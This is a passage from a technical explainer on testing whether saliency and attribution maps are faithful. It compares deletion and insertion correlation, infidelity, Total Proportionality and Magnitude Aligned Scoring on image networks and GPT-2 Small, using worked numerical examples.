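4. Calculate the linear correlation between these drops and the scores of the regions masked at the same steps.

Insertion Correlation starts from a blurred image, reveals the regions in the same order and correlates the rises in the class score with the regions' saliency scores. Both correlations range from −1 to 1, and equal 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

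Gomez and colleagues applied the tests to CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The table shows the results for five attribution methods on a ResNet50 network. Two are RISE and Grad-CAM, and the other three are variants of Grad-CAM that weight the grids in the last convolutional layer differently.

| Method | Deletion Correlation | Insertion Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.57 | −0.11 |
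| Ablation-CAM | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.35 | −0.12 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| Score-CAM | 0.32 | −0.05 |

Gomez and colleagues also tested five networks that produce a saliency map as part of their own calculation. Their Deletion Correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.41, and only one, ProtoTree, had a positive Insertion Correlation (0.04). Ten of the eleven insertion values in the study were below zero. Gomez and colleagues write that most of the scores reflect the effect of revealing a region about as well as random numbers would. They don't count this against the methods, because the methods weren't designed to be calibrated.

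The drops in this test differ from ordinary removal effects because every region except the first is removed from an already damaged image. This makes no difference if effects are additive, but it can decide the result if they are not. Suppose a method assigns nearly equal scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32 to the inputs of the product $x_1x_2x_3$, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero. Masking the first input reduces the output from 1 to 0, and masking the other two changes nothing, so the Deletion Correlation is 0.87. When the inputs are restored in the same order, the output stays at 0 until the last one is restored, so the Insertion Correlation is −0.87.

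Something similar may explain the bird results. If the network needs several parts of a bird to recognise the species, masking the first regions would lower the output a lot, while revealing the first regions would raise it only a little. The study did not test this explanation.

### Steering features inside a language model

The same kind of test also works on features other than pixels. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied it to GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as many features, few of which are active at once. Their autoencoder represents layer 7 of GPT-2 Small with 32,768 features.

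Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. They used SHAP to divide the probe's output among the features. To measure a feature's effect, they steered the model by increasing the feature's activation, then recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They did this for 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5 per cent of sentences.

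The rank correlation between the size of a feature's average SHAP score and the size of its steering effect was 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a probe with one hidden layer. For the second probe, the correlation using Integrated Gradients scores was 0.278. When the signs of the scores and effects were included, the SHAP correlation was indistinguishable from zero for both probes. A rank correlation compares only the order of the features, so even a value of 1 would not show that the scores were proportional to the effects.

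The attribution methods agreed much more closely with one another than with the steering effects. On the second probe, the rank correlations between SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Someone who compared only these methods might have taken their agreement as evidence that the scores were right.

However, SHAP divided the probe's output among the features, while steering measured the language model's output. For a linear probe, SHAP calculates exactly how much each feature adds to the probe's output relative to the background sentences, so errors in that calculation cannot explain the correlation of 0.256. The correlation shows that a feature's contribution to the probe poorly predicts the effect of increasing that feature in the model.

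The result for signs probably comes from averaging, at least with the linear probe. A feature's SHAP score in that probe is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the background average. Over many sentences from the same source, positive and negative differences nearly cancel, so the sign of the average score is largely due to chance. This cancellation doesn't affect the weights, whose correlation with the signed effects was 0.41.

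Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared scores and effects within single sentences, this time by setting features to zero. For the linear probe, the correlation between the sizes of the scores and effects was 0.41 over all the features compared, but 0.20 over those that were active in the sentence. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so giving such features low scores raises the correlation even if a method orders the active ones poorly. Similarly, when the baseline for an image is black, its black pixels have an effect of 0 and, under many methods, a score of 0, which raises the correlation without testing the ratios between the other pixels.

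### Many pixels at once

A map's scores can match the effect of removing each pixel alone but not the effect of removing several at once, so other tests remove many pixels together. Ancona and colleagues measured how closely each method meets their Sensitivity-$n$ condition, which requires the scores of any $n$ features to sum to the change in output when those features are removed.

For each input and each value of $n$, from 1 to about 80 per cent of the features, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and replaced each set with zeros. They then correlated the drops in output with the summed scores of the removed features, and averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. The datasets were MNIST digits, small photographs from CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs and IMDB film reviews. The networks ranged from very simple ones to Inception V3, a large image classifier.

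Occlusion of single features has a correlation of exactly 1 at $n = 1$, because its scores are the effects of removing one feature. Its correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew in all the experiments. On simple networks it remained fairly high for medium-sized sets, but Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP to anyone interested in the joint effect of many features. This fits their earlier observation on a single digit, where removing pixels in the order given by occlusion had the largest effect only for about the first 20 pixels.

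Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had similar correlations at most values of $n$, except on a recurrent network that multiplies signals. LRP did badly on networks with activation functions that don't output zero when the input is zero, such as the sigmoid. On Inception V3, the gradient-based methods often got the sign of an effect wrong.

The best result came from a very shallow network that classified the film reviews. All methods gave the same scores for this network, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every $n$. Ancona and colleagues conclude that the network was close to linear, with each word contributing regardless of its context. Since every method produced good attributions, their quality reflects the simplicity of the model.

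On large images, 100 random sets are a very small sample of all possible sets. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, repeated the Sensitivity-$n$ test 100 times on the same 256 images from each of eight datasets. The results varied much less when they removed random segments (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) instead of random pixels, and the improvement was greatest for the largest images. But they gave each segment the average score of its pixels, not the sum, so unless all segments are the same size, their version does not test whether a group's total score predicts its effect.

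In 2020, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed nearly the same measurement under the name of faithfulness, for one chosen set size $n$:

$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{|S| = n}\left(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; u(D) - u(D \setminus S)\right)$$

They tested it mainly on tabular data. With two features removed at a time and a baseline of zero, SHAP had the highest faithfulness on census records (0.62) and iris flower measurements (0.67). On hospital records, with ten features removed, DeepLIFT had the highest score, 0.84. When the baseline was each feature's average instead of zero, DeepLIFT fell to 0.54, and a method that estimates Shapley values by random sampling scored highest, at 0.58.

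Bhatt and colleagues write that the change in output should be proportional to the sum of the scores, but they measure this by a correlation, which can be high even when the relationship is not proportional.

### Why a correlation cannot confirm ratios

The correlation between scores and effects is 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, whether or not that line passes through the origin. In the example with effects of 1, 2 and 3, scores of 11, 12 and 13 therefore correlate perfectly with the effects, even though the third region has three times the effect of the first and a score only 1.18 times as high.

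Removing several regions together doesn't reveal the offset if every set has the same number of regions. Adding a constant $c$ to every score adds $nc$ to the sum for every set of $n$ regions, so all the points move by the same distance. The pairs in the example have summed scores of 23, 24 and 25 and effects of 3, 4 and 5, which again gives a correlation of 1. The same applies to the faithfulness measure and to each value of $n$ in the experiments of Ancona and colleagues. Their condition excludes offsets because it requires the sums to equal the effects, but an offset goes undetected when a correlation replaces that equation.

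Comparing sets of different sizes makes an offset visible, since larger sets contain more of it. But if we calculate the correlation across all seven possible groups of the three regions, it falls only from 1 to 0.92 for scores of 11, 12 and 13, and most readers would still take 0.92 as strong support for the map.

A check for proportionality therefore has to fit a line through the origin or compare predicted and measured effects directly. Other tests compare a group's share of the attribution with its share of the output, so offsets affect their results too.

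### Squared error

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error, partly because it is easier to minimise. They called it infidelity:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Big(I^\top \Phi - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

$I$ is a random change that is subtracted from the image $x$, and $\Phi$ holds each pixel's score per unit of change. $I^\top\Phi$ is the drop in the class score that the map predicts, and the remaining term is the drop that actually occurs. If the scores already measure each pixel's whole contribution, as in Integrated Gradients, and each change removes a random group of pixels $A$, the formula becomes the average of $(\phi(A) - \Delta(A))^2$.

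Both an offset and a wrong scale increase infidelity. For some purposes this is too strict, because doubling all scores leaves the ratios intact. Many calculations therefore first multiply the scores by the number that makes the error smallest:

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(A)\,\Delta(A)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(A)^2\big]}$$

After this step, the error is zero only if $\Delta(A) = \beta\,\phi(A)$ for every group tested. If the effects aren't all zero, that is the definition of proportionality, with $k = 1/\beta$. The table shows the results of the tests on the three regions with effects of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation and infidelity tests remove one region at a time.

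| Scores | Deletion area | Correlation | Infidelity | Infidelity after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.39 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 0.39 | 1 | 4.67 | 0 |
| 11, 12, 13 | 0.39 | 1 | 100 | 0.46 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 3 | 0.37 |
| 2, 2, 2 | depends on how ties are broken | undefined | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −1, −2, −3 | 0.61 | −1 | 18.67 | 0 |

Only the last column separates the maps with correct ratios from the others, and only if the sign of $\beta$ is also checked. In the last row $\beta$ is −1 because every sign in the map is reversed. The size of an error is hard to judge without a baseline. A map that treats all regions as equal has a scaled infidelity of 0.67, and the map with the offset, whose scores are 11, 12 and 13, is only a little better at 0.46.

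The scores 11, 12 and 13 do better than 1, 2 and 6 on the correlation, but worse on both versions of infidelity. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two tests rank-non-equivalent if they can put the same two explanations in opposite order. In their analysis, tests differ in which altered inputs they examine, what response they count in an explanation's favour, and how they combine the responses, such as by an average or a correlation. They argue that the choice of test has to follow from what the explanation is supposed to claim. This rules out the correlation for a claim about ratios.

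Published infidelity values aren't always calculated the same way. Yeh and colleagues scaled the scores first, as did Gevaert and colleagues. In Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, scaling is optional and off by default, according to its *Metrics* documentation. Without scaling, one method can have a higher infidelity than another merely because its scores are in different units.

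### What the infidelity experiments found

Yeh and colleagues removed random square patches from images and averaged the scaled infidelity over 50 images per dataset. The last row of the table is for a map calculated to have the lowest possible infidelity for these patches.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
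| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not tested |
| Map with the least infidelity | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The map in the last row necessarily has the lowest error, because it was fitted to minimise the error this test measures, but it is still a useful benchmark. Integrated Gradients had four to seven times its error, so interactions in the network cannot fully explain the poor fit. Other scores for the same pixels would have predicted the effects of removing patches much better.

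The experiment also tested SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image and which its inventors had judged by eye. SmoothGrad lowered the infidelity of gradient times input and of Integrated Gradients on all three datasets, though the reductions for Integrated Gradients were small, for example from 1.88 to 1.72 on MNIST. Because the scores had been scaled first, this suggests that smoothing makes the ratios between scores more accurate as well as making the maps look cleaner.

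In a further experiment, 16 people had to work out from saliency maps whether a network recognised birds and frogs by the picture or by a caption beside it. They were right 88 per cent of the time with maps that minimised infidelity for removing either half of the image. They were right 47 to 53 per cent of the time with gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, about as often as by guessing. This shows that low infidelity can help people, but they only had to tell which half mattered more.

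Which map has the lowest infidelity depends on the changes that the tester chooses. Yeh and colleagues proved that several familiar methods are optimal for different choices:

- If the changes remove one pixel at a time, the best map is the occlusion map.
- If they alter one pixel by a tiny amount, it is the gradient.
- If they remove random groups with a particular set of probabilities, it consists of the Shapley values.
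- If they only replace the whole image with the baseline, any complete set of scores has an infidelity of zero.

Sarpong and Commey describe the best map, in general, as a least-squares solution for the chosen distribution of changes. In this regression, the scores are the coefficients that best predict the measured effects. Low infidelity therefore supports the scores only for changes like those tested, and it does not establish which kind of effect a reader should care about.

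When features interact, even the best map may have an error. For $x_1x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, removing either input or both lowers the output by 1. If each of these three removals is equally likely, the lowest possible infidelity is 0.11, with scores of 2/3 and 2/3. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give 1/2 and 1/2, with an infidelity of 0.17, and occlusion gives 1 and 1, with an infidelity of 0.33. The minimum of 0.11 is due to the model, and only the excess is due to the method. After scaling, all three maps have an infidelity of 0.11, because they agree on the ratio.

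### How to interpret a low correlation

A low correlation rules out exact proportionality for the effects tested. A network normally gives the same output each time it receives the same image, so measurement noise can't explain the low correlation. If scores were proportional, with the right sign, to the effects of removing every possible group, their correlation with those effects would be exactly 1 in any sample of groups whose effects differ. The effects would also be additive, so masking regions one after another would give a correlation of 1 too. Average Deletion Correlations of 0.57 and below show that scores in the bird maps were not generally proportional in this way.

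But the correlation doesn't measure how closely the ratios between scores match the ratios between effects. Suppose three regions have effects of 10, 10.1 and 9.9 and scores of 10.1, 9.9 and 10. Every ratio between scores is within about 3 per cent of the correct one, yet the correlation is −0.5, because the effects are so similar that small errors determine the order of the scores. Infidelity, which measures squared error, does show that the map is good. It is 0.02 for this map and would be about 100 for a map of zeros.

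Xie and Al-Moubayed warn that testing only the features with the highest SHAP scores narrows the range of scores, which makes the correlation artificially low. This is one reason they reported results for all 116 features.

The correlation can also be zero when scores and effects are closely related. If three regions have effects of −2, 0 and 2, a map of absolute values gives them scores of 2, 0 and 2. The scores equal the sizes of the effects, so their correlation with those sizes is 1, but their correlation with the signed effects is 0.

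Scores can also be accurate for an effect that the test doesn't measure. Occlusion scores give the exact effect of removing each pixel alone, even if they correlate poorly with the effects of removing a thousand pixels together. Similarly, the near-zero Insertion Correlations on bird photographs come from restoring regions to a blurred image in one particular order, so they are weak evidence of how well the scores match the effect of removing a single region from the intact photograph. Unnatural test images can distort the measured effects too.

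One way to tell a bad map from an insensitive test is to include cases with a known answer. Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 pairs of sentences by deleting the one word that carried the sentiment or adding a clause with a clear sentiment. They first checked whether the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved in the expected direction. It did in 77 per cent of the deletions and 70 per cent of the additions, so the measurement itself often failed to detect the known changes.

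They then checked whether the scores could pick out the features whose activation had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.79 for added clauses and 0.52 for deleted words. A weak correlation between scores and steering effects in this model could therefore come from the scores, the measurement or both.

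## Does an equal share of attribution carry an equal share of the output?

If scores are proportional to effects, two groups of pixels with the same share of the attribution change the output by the same amount, even if one group has three bright pixels and the other a thousand faint ones. Two published measures use shares to test the size of the scores as well as their order. Total Proportionality compares two groups with equal shares of the attribution. Magnitude Aligned Scoring compares a group's share of the attribution with its share of the output.

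### Total Proportionality

Wang and colleagues built one version of their test for each of their two definitions of proportionality. The version called Total Proportionality for Necessity removes pixels from the image.

1. Take the pixels with positive scores and sort them.
2. Starting with the highest score, replace pixels with the baseline value until the replaced pixels hold a share $k$ of the positive attribution. Record the output.
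3. Return to the intact image and do the same from the lowest score up, until the replaced pixels again hold the share $k$. Record the output.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two outputs, which is the gap at $k$.
5. Average the gap over all shares from 0 to 1.

Let $T_k$ be the highest-scoring pixels that together hold the share $k$, $B_k$ the lowest-scoring pixels that hold the same share, and $P$ the set of all pixels with positive scores. As before, $u(S)$ is the class score when only the pixels in $S$ keep their values. The measure is

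$$\text{TPN} = \frac{1}{r\,u(D)} \int_0^1 \big|u(D \setminus T_k) - u(D \setminus B_k)\big|\, dk, \qquad r = \min\left\{\frac{u(\emptyset)}{u(D \setminus P)},\, 1\right\}$$

The ideal value is 0. Dividing by $u(D)$, the output for the intact image, puts images with different class scores on the same scale.

Dividing by $r$ penalizes maps that miss important pixels. If removing every positively scored pixel brings the output down to its baseline value, $r$ is 1. If the output stays higher, $r$ is smaller and the result gets worse. But a gap of zero divided by $r$ is still zero, so a map whose positive scores all fall on pixels that don't affect the output gets a perfect result. The penalty can also be very large when the outputs are tiny probabilities. If the baseline image has a class probability of 0.001 and removing the positive pixels leaves 0.01, $r$ is 0.1 and the measure grows tenfold.

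Total Proportionality for Sufficiency starts from the baseline image and adds pixels instead:

$$\text{TPS} = \frac{1}{r'\,u(D)} \int_0^1 \big|u(T_k) - u(B_k)\big|\, dk, \qquad r' = \min\left\{\frac{u(P)}{u(D)},\, 1\right\}$$

Wang and colleagues explain the difference between necessity and sufficiency with a network that has learned to use the pole to recognise stop signs. If the pole is necessary, the network misses signs that have no pole, and if it is sufficient, the network detects a sign wherever there is a pole.

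When every pixel has a positive score, however, the two measures are identical. Gevaert and colleagues point out that adding the most important pixels to a blank image is the same as removing all the others from the original. So removing the top 30 per cent of the attribution produces the same picture as adding the bottom 70 per cent to the blank image, and every gap in one test also occurs in the other. Any difference between the results comes from pixels with zero or negative scores, which stay visible throughout the necessity test and hidden throughout the sufficiency test.

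Wang and colleagues also relate their measure to Sensitivity-$n$, a condition from Ancona and colleagues that the scores of any $n$ features sum to the effect of removing them. If the scores meet this condition for the number of pixels in $T_k$ and the number in $B_k$, removing either set lowers the output by the same amount, so the gap is zero. The converse is false, because doubling every score leaves the shares and the gap unchanged, but the sums no longer equal the effects.

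### What a gap of zero means

The model $2a + b + c$ outputs 4 when all inputs are 1, and the baseline is zero. The table shows the outputs after removing half of the attribution for three sets of scores.

| Scores of *a*, *b*, *c* | Highest-scoring half | Output without it | Lowest-scoring half | Output without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | *a* | 2 | *b* and *c* | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2 | *c* | 3 | *a* and *b* | 1 | 2 |
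| 3, 2, 1 | *a* | 2 | *b* and *c* | 2 | 0 |

The first set is correct and has no gap. The second gives the largest score to the wrong feature, and its gap is half of the output. The third gives $b$ twice the score of $c$ even though they contribute equally, but it also has no gap, because the test removes $b$ and $c$ together and their errors cancel.

With only three features, one half is the only share between none and all that both removal orders can reach exactly. A real image has thousands of pixels, so the test can compare many more shares. Suppose each feature is a region of many small pixels that share its score and effect equally. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, removing a sixth of the attribution from the top leaves an output of 3.33, and removing a sixth from the bottom leaves 3. The full measure for these scores is 0.04, so it detects their error, but only weakly. It is 0 for the correct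 scores, and 0.19 or 0.31 for scores of 1, 1 and 2, depending on which of the tied regions the test removes first.

Another problem, which remains however many pixels there are, is that removing equal shares of the attribution can lower the output by different amounts. For example, $(p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4)^2$ is 16 when every pixel is 1. With a baseline of zero and equal scores, removing one pixel leaves 9, removing two leaves 4 and removing three leaves 1, whichever pixels are removed, so the gap is 0 at every step. Yet removing a quarter of the attribution lowers the output by 7, and removing half lowers it by 12, which is only about 1.7 times as much.

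The gap is zero here because the effect depends only on the share removed, so equal shares have equal effects. Proportionality also requires that doubling the share doubles the effect, but the test only compares equal shares. In the slides for their talk, Wang and colleagues motivate the measure by saying that a pixel with twice the score should be twice as important. Their general definition requires this, but they describe comparing equal shares as an indirect way to measure it.

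A map with no information can also get a nearly perfect result. Suppose an additive model takes 10,000 pixels, half of which contribute 2 each and half 1 each, and a map gives them all the same score. If the software breaks ties at random, both orders remove random groups of the same size. Two random halves of the pixels have almost the same total contribution, so the gap is nearly always below 1 per cent of the output.

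### Results on ImageNet photographs

Wang and colleagues ran both tests on 9,600 ImageNet photographs with VGG16, a convolutional network. They compared gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, one variant of LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through each ReLU. They also measured how well each method orders the pixels, using scores related to the deletion and insertion areas.

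No method was best on all four criteria. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had slightly better proportionality for necessity, while LRP and guided backpropagation had slightly better proportionality for sufficiency. The slides also recommend DeepLIFT for sufficiency, though the paper doesn't, which suggests the differences were small.

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which are complete methods, ranked pixels by necessity better than gradient times input did, but their scores were not significantly more proportional. Wang and colleagues think this is because completeness fixes only the sum of the scores.

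For sufficiency, Grad-CAM did best on ordering but poorly on proportionality. Wang and colleagues were not surprised, because no axiom guarantees that enlarging a coarse grid produces proportional scores for individual pixels.

They also use the results to interpret individual maps. In a photograph of a dog and a woman, the SmoothGrad map is fainter around the woman. Because SmoothGrad did well on proportionality for necessity, they conclude that the woman is less necessary than the dog for the class "dog". This may well be right, but the measure is limited evidence for it, because even a map of identical scores can have a small gap. It would be even weaker evidence that the woman is, say, a third as necessary.

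### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

The other measure compares the two shares directly. In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) require a feature's score to be proportional to the change the feature causes in the output, which they call proportional sensitivity. They therefore want a test whose result stays the same when all the scores are rescaled by the same factor but changes when a constant is added to them.

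The insertion version restores pixels to a blurred image, as the ordinary insertion test does, and records two numbers after each step $k$. The model response $\text{MR}_k$ is the class probability, rescaled to rise from 0 to 1 without ever falling. The density response $\text{DR}_k$ is the share of the attribution restored so far:

$$\text{DR}_k = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}, \qquad \text{AP}_k = \big|\text{MR}_k - \text{DR}_k\big|$$

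The alignment penalty, $\text{AP}_k$, is 0 throughout if every step restores the same share of the output as of the attribution. The final score is the area under the model response minus the area under the penalty, and higher is better.

The deletion version goes from the original image to a black one, and both curves fall from 1 to 0. A low area under the curve is good in this version, so the measure adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. Both versions cut off values below 0 or above 1 on the combined curve. Walker and colleagues also suggest subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to balance the two.

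The worked example consists of two saliency maps for a photograph of a warplane, one from guided backpropagation and one from left Integrated Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients. The maps look alike, but the second has more faint background noise.

| Map | Area under model response | Alignment penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Integrated Gradients | 0.992 | 0.183 | 0.809 |
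| Guided backpropagation | 0.975 | 0.067 | 0.908 |

The ordinary insertion area favours left Integrated Gradients, but the penalty reverses the ranking. Wherever the model response is above the density response, the penalty subtracts the difference, which leaves exactly the density response. An insertion area of 0.992 means the probability was close to its maximum almost from the start, so the final score is nearly the same as the area under the density curve. That area measures how concentrated the attribution is in the first pixels, and guided backpropagation scored higher because its map was more concentrated.

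### Offsets, consistency and baselines

Walker and colleagues tested the measure on ImageNet photographs and on RESISC45, a collection of aerial and satellite images, using a convolutional network (ResNet-101) and a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into square patches. They first added a constant to every score, between 5 and 50 per cent of the map's maximum. The deletion and insertion areas and two related measures did not change, while the Magnitude Aligned Scoring curves shifted by 20 to 28 per cent of their original area. Magnitude Aligned Scoring therefore fixes a real defect of the older tests, although any measure that uses the values of the scores would respond to an offset in some way.

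Next they checked whether each measure ranked three attribution methods in the same order across 5,000 images. Their index of agreement is 1 if the order never changes. On ImageNet with ResNet-101, the insertion version scored 0.63, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary insertion area, and the deletion version scored 0.68, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary deletion area. By their count, the new measure was more consistent in 11 of 12 comparisons. On the aerial images with the same network, the insertion version scored only 0.16, so its ranking varied a great deal between images.

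Replacing the blurred and black baselines with random values or the dataset's average colour changed the rankings less under Magnitude Aligned Scoring than under the ordinary area under the curve in all 24 comparisons. For deletion on ImageNet with ResNet-101 and random values, the rank correlation between the rankings before and after the replacement was 0.68 with Magnitude Aligned Scoring and 0.37 with the ordinary area.

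Neither result shows that the measure can detect whether attribution scores are proportional. The density response depends only on the map, so this part of the score stays the same when the baseline changes. The maps from the three methods in the ResNet-101 test differ visibly in noise, so a measure based only on how concentrated each map is, without running the network, might also rank the methods very consistently.

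### The alignment penalty on four pixels

Total Proportionality does not penalize equal scores when the output is the square of the sum of four pixels, but the alignment penalty does. The table shows this for insertion, using the class score instead of the probability.

| Pixels restored | Share of attribution | Share of output | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
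| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an average penalty of 0.16. The area under the model response is 0.34, so the score is 0.19, or 0.22 after cutting off negative values. Deletion has the same penalty, because removing one pixel takes away 25 per cent of the attribution and 44 per cent of the output.

But a smaller penalty does not always mean better attribution scores. In the deletion test, removing the four pixels one after another lowers the output by 7, 5, 3 and 1. Attribution scores of 7, 5, 3 and 1 match these drops exactly, so their penalty is 0 and their deletion score is 0.34, better than the 0.50 for equal attribution scores. Yet the pixels are interchangeable, and removing any one of them from the intact image lowers the output by 7. As with Deletion Correlation, the drops along the sequence are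 not the effects of removing each pixel alone.

The insertion test favours a different set of scores. The output rises by 1, 3, 5 and 7 as the test restores the pixels, so scores that matched these rises would have to increase from the first pixel restored to the last. The test restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so the scores can't increase in that order, and equal scores get the lowest possible penalty.

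Redundant pixels can make the result even more lopsided. In the earlier example of a network that recognises a zebra from any one of ten stripes, restoring the first stripe raises the output from 0 to 1. A map that gives all its attribution to a single stripe has no penalty and gets an insertion score of 0.95, while a map that divides it equally among the ten identical stripes gets 0.50. The deletion version gives both maps 0.95, so it doesn't correct the single-stripe map's advantage.

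### A perfect map can get 0.5

The final score combines the fit between the attribution scores and the output with the steepness of the model response. Suppose a model averages its pixels, which all have the same value, and a map gives them equal attribution scores. Both curves are straight diagonal lines. The penalty is 0, but the area under the model response is 0.5, so the final score is 0.5 for both insertion and deletion, which is the best score any map of this model could get.

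Suppose a model uses only one of 100 pixels, and a map gives that pixel half of the attribution and divides the rest equally among the 99 pixels the model ignores. The map's insertion score is about 0.75. This map is badly wrong, but it scores higher than a perfectly proportional map of the other model.

For a single additive model whose pixels all contribute positively, the score identifies the right map. Ordering pixels by their contributions makes the model response rise as fast as possible, and attribution values proportional to those contributions bring the penalty to zero. The score can therefore be used to compare maps of the same image and network when effects are close to additive. But it isn't an absolute scale, so 0.8, for example, doesn't mean "nearly proportional".

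The alignment penalty also depends on the choice of output, because the formula uses a probability as the model response. In the earlier image, three regions each add 2 to the logit, and the class probability is 0.998. Equal scores are exactly proportional to the regions' effects on the logit, but they get an alignment penalty of 0.24 when compared with effects on the probability. A user who wants to explain logits would have to replace the probability in the formula with the logit.

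The calculation also discards signs. The density response uses absolute values, and the rescaling removes any fall in the model response during insertion. The measure therefore can't show whether a pixel that counts against the class correctly has a negative score.

### The case of guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation was among the better methods for sufficiency in the test by Wang and colleagues, and it consistently scored higher than left Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient under Magnitude Aligned Scoring on ImageNet with ResNet-101. But it fails a simple check of whether a map depends on the network at all.

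*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes a check that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The weights contain everything the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when they are replaced. For example, the gradient of the linear function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes whenever the weights do.

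*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes results in which the gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map looked similar even after the randomisation had reached the whole network. The textbook calls guided backpropagation essentially an edge detector.

The rule for ReLUs seems to be responsible. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tried with an unmodified gradient calculation were sensitive to randomisation. But the choice of task also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tried to remove confounding factors from the check, and found that guided and plain backpropagation passed a modified version equally well on a set of specially designed tasks.

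A map that hardly depends on the network can still match the network's response. Both share-based measures test the finished map on the network without examining how it was produced, and outlines often contain enough information to recognise an object. If an edge detector highlights the outline of a warplane, restoring those pixels first may quickly raise the class probability. The map's attribution is also concentrated in those pixels, so the alignment penalty is small. This explanation is plausible, but neither group of researchers tested it.

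Suppose a method always assigns scores of 2, 1 and 1 to features $a$, $b$ and $c$, whatever the model, and each feature equals 1. The scores are exactly right for the model $2a + b + c$. For $a + b + 2c$, removing $a$ leaves an output of 3, while removing $b$ and $c$ leaves 1, a gap of 2, even though each removal takes away half the total score. A good result on one network is therefore no evidence that the method will be accurate on another. Users often want to find out whether a network relies on something other than edges, and a good result on a different network is a poor reason to trust the method for that.

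Wang and colleagues cite the failed check and decline to recommend any interpretation of guided backpropagation. By contrast, in their warplane example, Walker and colleagues describe the higher score for guided backpropagation as the expected result because its map is sharper and less noisy. But a sharper map isn't necessarily more accurate, since the background noise in the other map could reflect small effects accurately. Before counting the reversed ranking as a success of the measure, one would need to remove the background pixels and see whether the output changes.

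### Later uses of the measure

Researchers have since used Magnitude Aligned Scoring to test the size of attribution scores. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies it to models that process images and text together. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) use it in *FRInGe* to measure what they call attribution calibration. Their method, a relative of Integrated Gradients, follows a path from the network's actual prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes.

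On the network ResNet-18, Martino and Tschiatschek's method had a penalised insertion score of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for Integrated Gradients and 0.58 for Blur Integrated Gradients, which gradually blurs the image. On the ordinary insertion area, Blur Integrated Gradients scored higher than their method, 0.56 to 0.49. They suggest that it may have an advantage on this measure because the test also blurs the image. Their method's penalised score can be higher than its ordinary area because Magnitude Aligned Scoring first rescales the model response.

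*Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) goes further and builds maps to do well on the measure. The method first searches for a good order of the image patches, then chooses scores that make the density response follow the model response. The insertion and deletion curves usually require different scores, so the method averages them. In the four-pixel model, the rises are 1, 3, 5 and 7 and the drops are 7, 5, 3 and 1, so the average is 4 for every pixel, the same as the Shapley values.

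To prevent ties, the method then multiplies each score by a factor that falls from almost 2 for the first patch in the order to 1 for the last. This turns the four equal scores into 7, 6, 5 and 4. Walker, Jha and Ewetz write that with many patches this barely increases the alignment penalty. The adjustment can still nearly double the ratio between two scores. They also acknowledge that Magnitude Aligned Scoring encourages sparse maps, which highlight only as much of an object as the network needs.

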